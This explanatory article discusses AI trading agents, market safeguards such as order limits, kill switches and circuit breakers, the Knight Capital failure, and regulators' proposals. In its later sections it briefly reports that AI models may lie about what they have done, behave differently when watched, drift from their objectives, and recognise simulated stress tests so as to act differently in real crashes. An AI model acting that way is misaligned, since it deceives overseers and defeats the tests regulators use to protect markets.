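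Another survey seems to contradict this one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. But "autonomy" can include sorting documents or answering a customer without help, which is very different from selling shares.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the large trading firms that do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast.

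The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, reached a similar view in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority.

An agent that only advises can still affect prices, because many traders might follow the same recommendation to sell. But each trader has to read it and decide, which spreads the selling over minutes or hours and gives some of them a chance to disagree.

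### Controls inside firms and brokers

A trading firm or its broker can stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. The main controls are:

- **Order limits**, which reject any single order that is too large or too far from the market price.
- **Position and loss limits**, which block further orders once a firm's total holding or loss reaches a set amount.
- **Kill switches**, which cancel all of a program's waiting orders and prevent new ones. A person usually operates the switch, but software can do it too.

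Suppose a firm limits each order to $5 million and its total position to $50 million. A faulty agent starts placing a $4 million buy order every second. Every order is within the order limit, but the thirteenth would exceed the position limit and is blocked, so the agent stops buying after about 12 seconds. A kill switch would also stop it, if someone noticed in time. Neither control sells the $48 million of shares the firm has already bought.

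In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes. It must also control these checks itself, so it cannot let a fast client skip them by sending orders straight to the exchange.

European Union rules in force since January 2018 are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its programs, limit the size and number of their orders, and be able to cancel all open orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. These rules apply to any program that sets the details of an order with little or no human involvement, so they already cover an AI agent that trades shares. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

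American futures markets have looser requirements. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated traders in 2015 but dropped them in 2020 and adopted broad principles that leave most details to the exchanges.

### How Knight Capital lost control

The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital's software ran out of control on 1 August 2012. A small mistake cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 settlement order.

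A technician had forgotten to install Knight's new code on one of its eight order-routing servers. When customers' orders reached that server that morning, a signal meant for the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's order, but it continued because an earlier change to the software had disabled the part that kept count.

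Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

People were in a position to intervene throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to all eight.

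An automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. The account that collected these trades had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the trading within about a second.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. The case shows that a rule requiring controls depends on how well each firm builds them. It also shows that a simple limit can act much faster than a group of experts, even when the fault has nothing to do with AI. Knight's orders moved some share prices by more than 10% but did not cause a market-wide crash, partly because the firm was buying some shares while selling others.

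### The case that existing rules carry over

A circuit breaker pauses trading in a share when its price falls far enough, whether the seller is a pension fund, a conventional program or an AI agent. A broker's order limit also applies regardless of who or what is trading. Both controls work without anyone having to predict what an agent will do or explain why it did it.

AI agents are not unusually fast, either. An agent that uses a large language model typically needs a second or more to read its data and decide, while high-frequency trading programs react in well under a thousandth of a second. Exchanges already have automatic pauses that can interrupt those programs. Smaller learned models can be much faster than a language model, but exchanges have had trading at that speed for well over a decade.

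A firm is also legally responsible for its orders whatever software produced them, just as Knight was. now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, insisted that a human must be responsible for each model.

Wang and Saxena's simulations partly support this case. Automatic halts prevented crashes in the simulations, but the fake headlines never triggered the existing US trading pause for single stocks, so its current thresholds did not help.

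### The case that they do not

The main objection is that many agents can cause a crash together while each obeys its own limits. Suppose 100 firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of index futures, and the same headline prompts all the agents to sell. Together they can sell $5 billion, more than the $4.1 billion the mutual fund set out to sell in 2010. Nothing would trigger a kill switch, because no order is too large and no firm exceeds its limit. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee warned such harm could arise even if every agent worked as its owner intended.

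Tobias Adrian, the outgoing head of the International Monetary Fund's capital markets department, gave a similar warning about herding and flash crashes in a July 2026 essay, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news report. In October 2024, the IMF had advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether their circuit breakers needed changing for AI-driven trading.

A firm may not know that its agent resembles its rivals'. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. If a supplier updated a model that many firms use, their agents could all start behaving differently at the same time.

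The second objection concerns human approval. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June 2026, Deputy Governor Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden considered it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person involved in every action an agent takes. If a firm's agents place 10,000 orders an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the firm needs about 83 people doing nothing else.

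Tired or hurried people also approve things they should not. British regulators found that when the Citigroup trader created the $444 billion basket by mistake in 2022, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling and could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Requiring approval would also slow down agents trying to buy during a flash crash, when the market needs buyers.

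Breeden's third concern was that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals or from public policy. For example, a firm might tell an agent to earn steady profits and find that it had learned to sell ahead of other investors' forced sales, even with every trade within the agent's limits. now財經 reports that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers because they lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched.

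Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible danger, the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

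The threat to liquidity is the hardest for existing safeguards to handle, because limits and kill switches can stop an agent from selling but cannot make anyone buy. In 2010 many firms' automatic stops worked as designed, and bids disappeared from the order book as a result.

### Testing the proposals

Regulators have so far relied mainly on guidance. On 23 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, has published 12 practices for using AI responsibly, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Better controls at each firm would make another failure like Knight Capital's less likely, but they would do little about 100 agents selling at once.

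Breeden raised three more possibilities for the Bank and its partners to explore. None exists yet, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who would act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breaker, triggered by prices | A set fall in prices | Exchanges' computers | Well under a second |
| Market-wide breaker, triggered by faulty models | Evidence that models are malfunctioning | Exchanges, regulators or the models' suppliers | Minutes at best |
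| Public-policy goals in agents' objectives | None, since the goals affect every decision | The agents | No extra time |
| Simulated stress tests | A timetable or a new kind of agent | Central banks and firms | Weeks or months before a crash |

#### A breaker for faulty models

A circuit breaker that responds only to prices would add little to the existing market-wide ones unless it had a lower threshold or covered more markets. To add more than that, it would have to respond to malfunctions in AI models, and someone would have to decide in the middle of a crash whether the models were malfunctioning or reacting to bad news.

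Hardly anyone could make that judgement in seconds. An exchange sees orders immediately, but only its own. Regulators can combine records from many markets, but American firms have until the next morning to report their orders to the shared database, and European firms have until the end of the next working day to report their trades. The SEC can order a halt to all American share trading, but the order takes effect only after the president says he or she does not object. Hall told the parliamentary committee that if the Bank noticed a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. That approach is sensible when a risk builds up over months, but it is far too slow for a five-minute crash.

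Switching off only the AI agents would require a way to recognise their orders. European rules already require records that identify the algorithm behind each order, but the identifier does not show which supplier's model the algorithm uses. The Financial Policy Committee raised a similar problem about agents acting for customers. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

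Switching off only the AI agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose the order book holds bids for 10,000 shares and investors are selling 4,000 shares a minute. Without new bids, the book would run out in two and a half minutes. AI agents account for half of the selling, but they also posted bids for 7,000 of the shares. Switching them off cuts the selling to 2,000 shares a minute but leaves bids for only 3,000 shares, so the book runs out in a minute and a half.

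The breaker could avoid this by blocking the agents' sales and leaving their bids in place. South Korea's sidecar, the nearest existing example, failed to stop two falls in July. A one-way block can also deter buyers, because market makers have a good reason not to bid if they cannot sell what they buy.

#### Public-policy goals inside the agents

If agents had a goal such as "avoid making a crash worse", nobody would have to detect a crash and intervene, because each agent would take the goal into account whenever it decided whether to trade. But following the goal would cost the agent's owner money.

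Suppose an agent expects a share to fall by $1, so it avoids a loss of $1 on each share it sells now. Selling pushes down the price it gets by one cent for every 1,000 shares. The agent's gain is therefore:

gain = shares sold × ($1 − $0.01 × thousands of shares sold)

The agent gains most by selling 50,000 shares at a discount of 50 cents, which earns its owner $25,000. If a regulator requires the agent to count the discount twice, once for its own cost and once for the harm to everyone else, it will sell only 25,000 shares, at a discount of 25 cents. The price falls half as far, but the owner's gain drops to $18,750.

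A firm that adopts this goal voluntarily gives up a quarter of its gain while its rivals keep theirs. It may also break its duty to its clients. So the goal would probably have to be compulsory, and regulators would need a way to check that agents were following it. The drift that worries Breeden could affect a public-policy goal as easily as a private one.

The goal could also do harm when the sellers are right. If bad news has made the share worth $1 less, an agent that holds back only delays the fall and leaves its clients with the loss. An agent whose lender demands repayment has to sell regardless of its goal.

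#### Simulated stress tests

A simulation could reveal beforehand that many agents would sell at once, though it cannot stop a crash that has started. The Bank has run a similar exercise with human decision-makers. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock, then told them how the others' actions had changed the market and asked again. The exercise began in June 2023, and the Bank published the final report in November 2024.

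Breeden noted that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, and possibly faster since. At that pace, it would double four times during a seventeen-month exercise, and the firms would probably have replaced the models they started with. A simulation that uses AI agents instead of questionnaires could run much faster and more often, which is part of the appeal of Project Logos.

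But the simulated agents would have to resemble the ones firms use, including their risk limits and private instructions, which firms have good reasons to keep secret. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that recognised a simulation might hold on to its shares during the test but sell them in a real crash.

Even an imperfect simulation could help regulators choose better settings for fast controls. They could use results like Kohli's to set how much an agent may sell in a minute, or how far firms' risk limits should differ. Computers at brokers and exchanges could then enforce those settings within milliseconds, without anyone having to work out during a crash which model was at fault.
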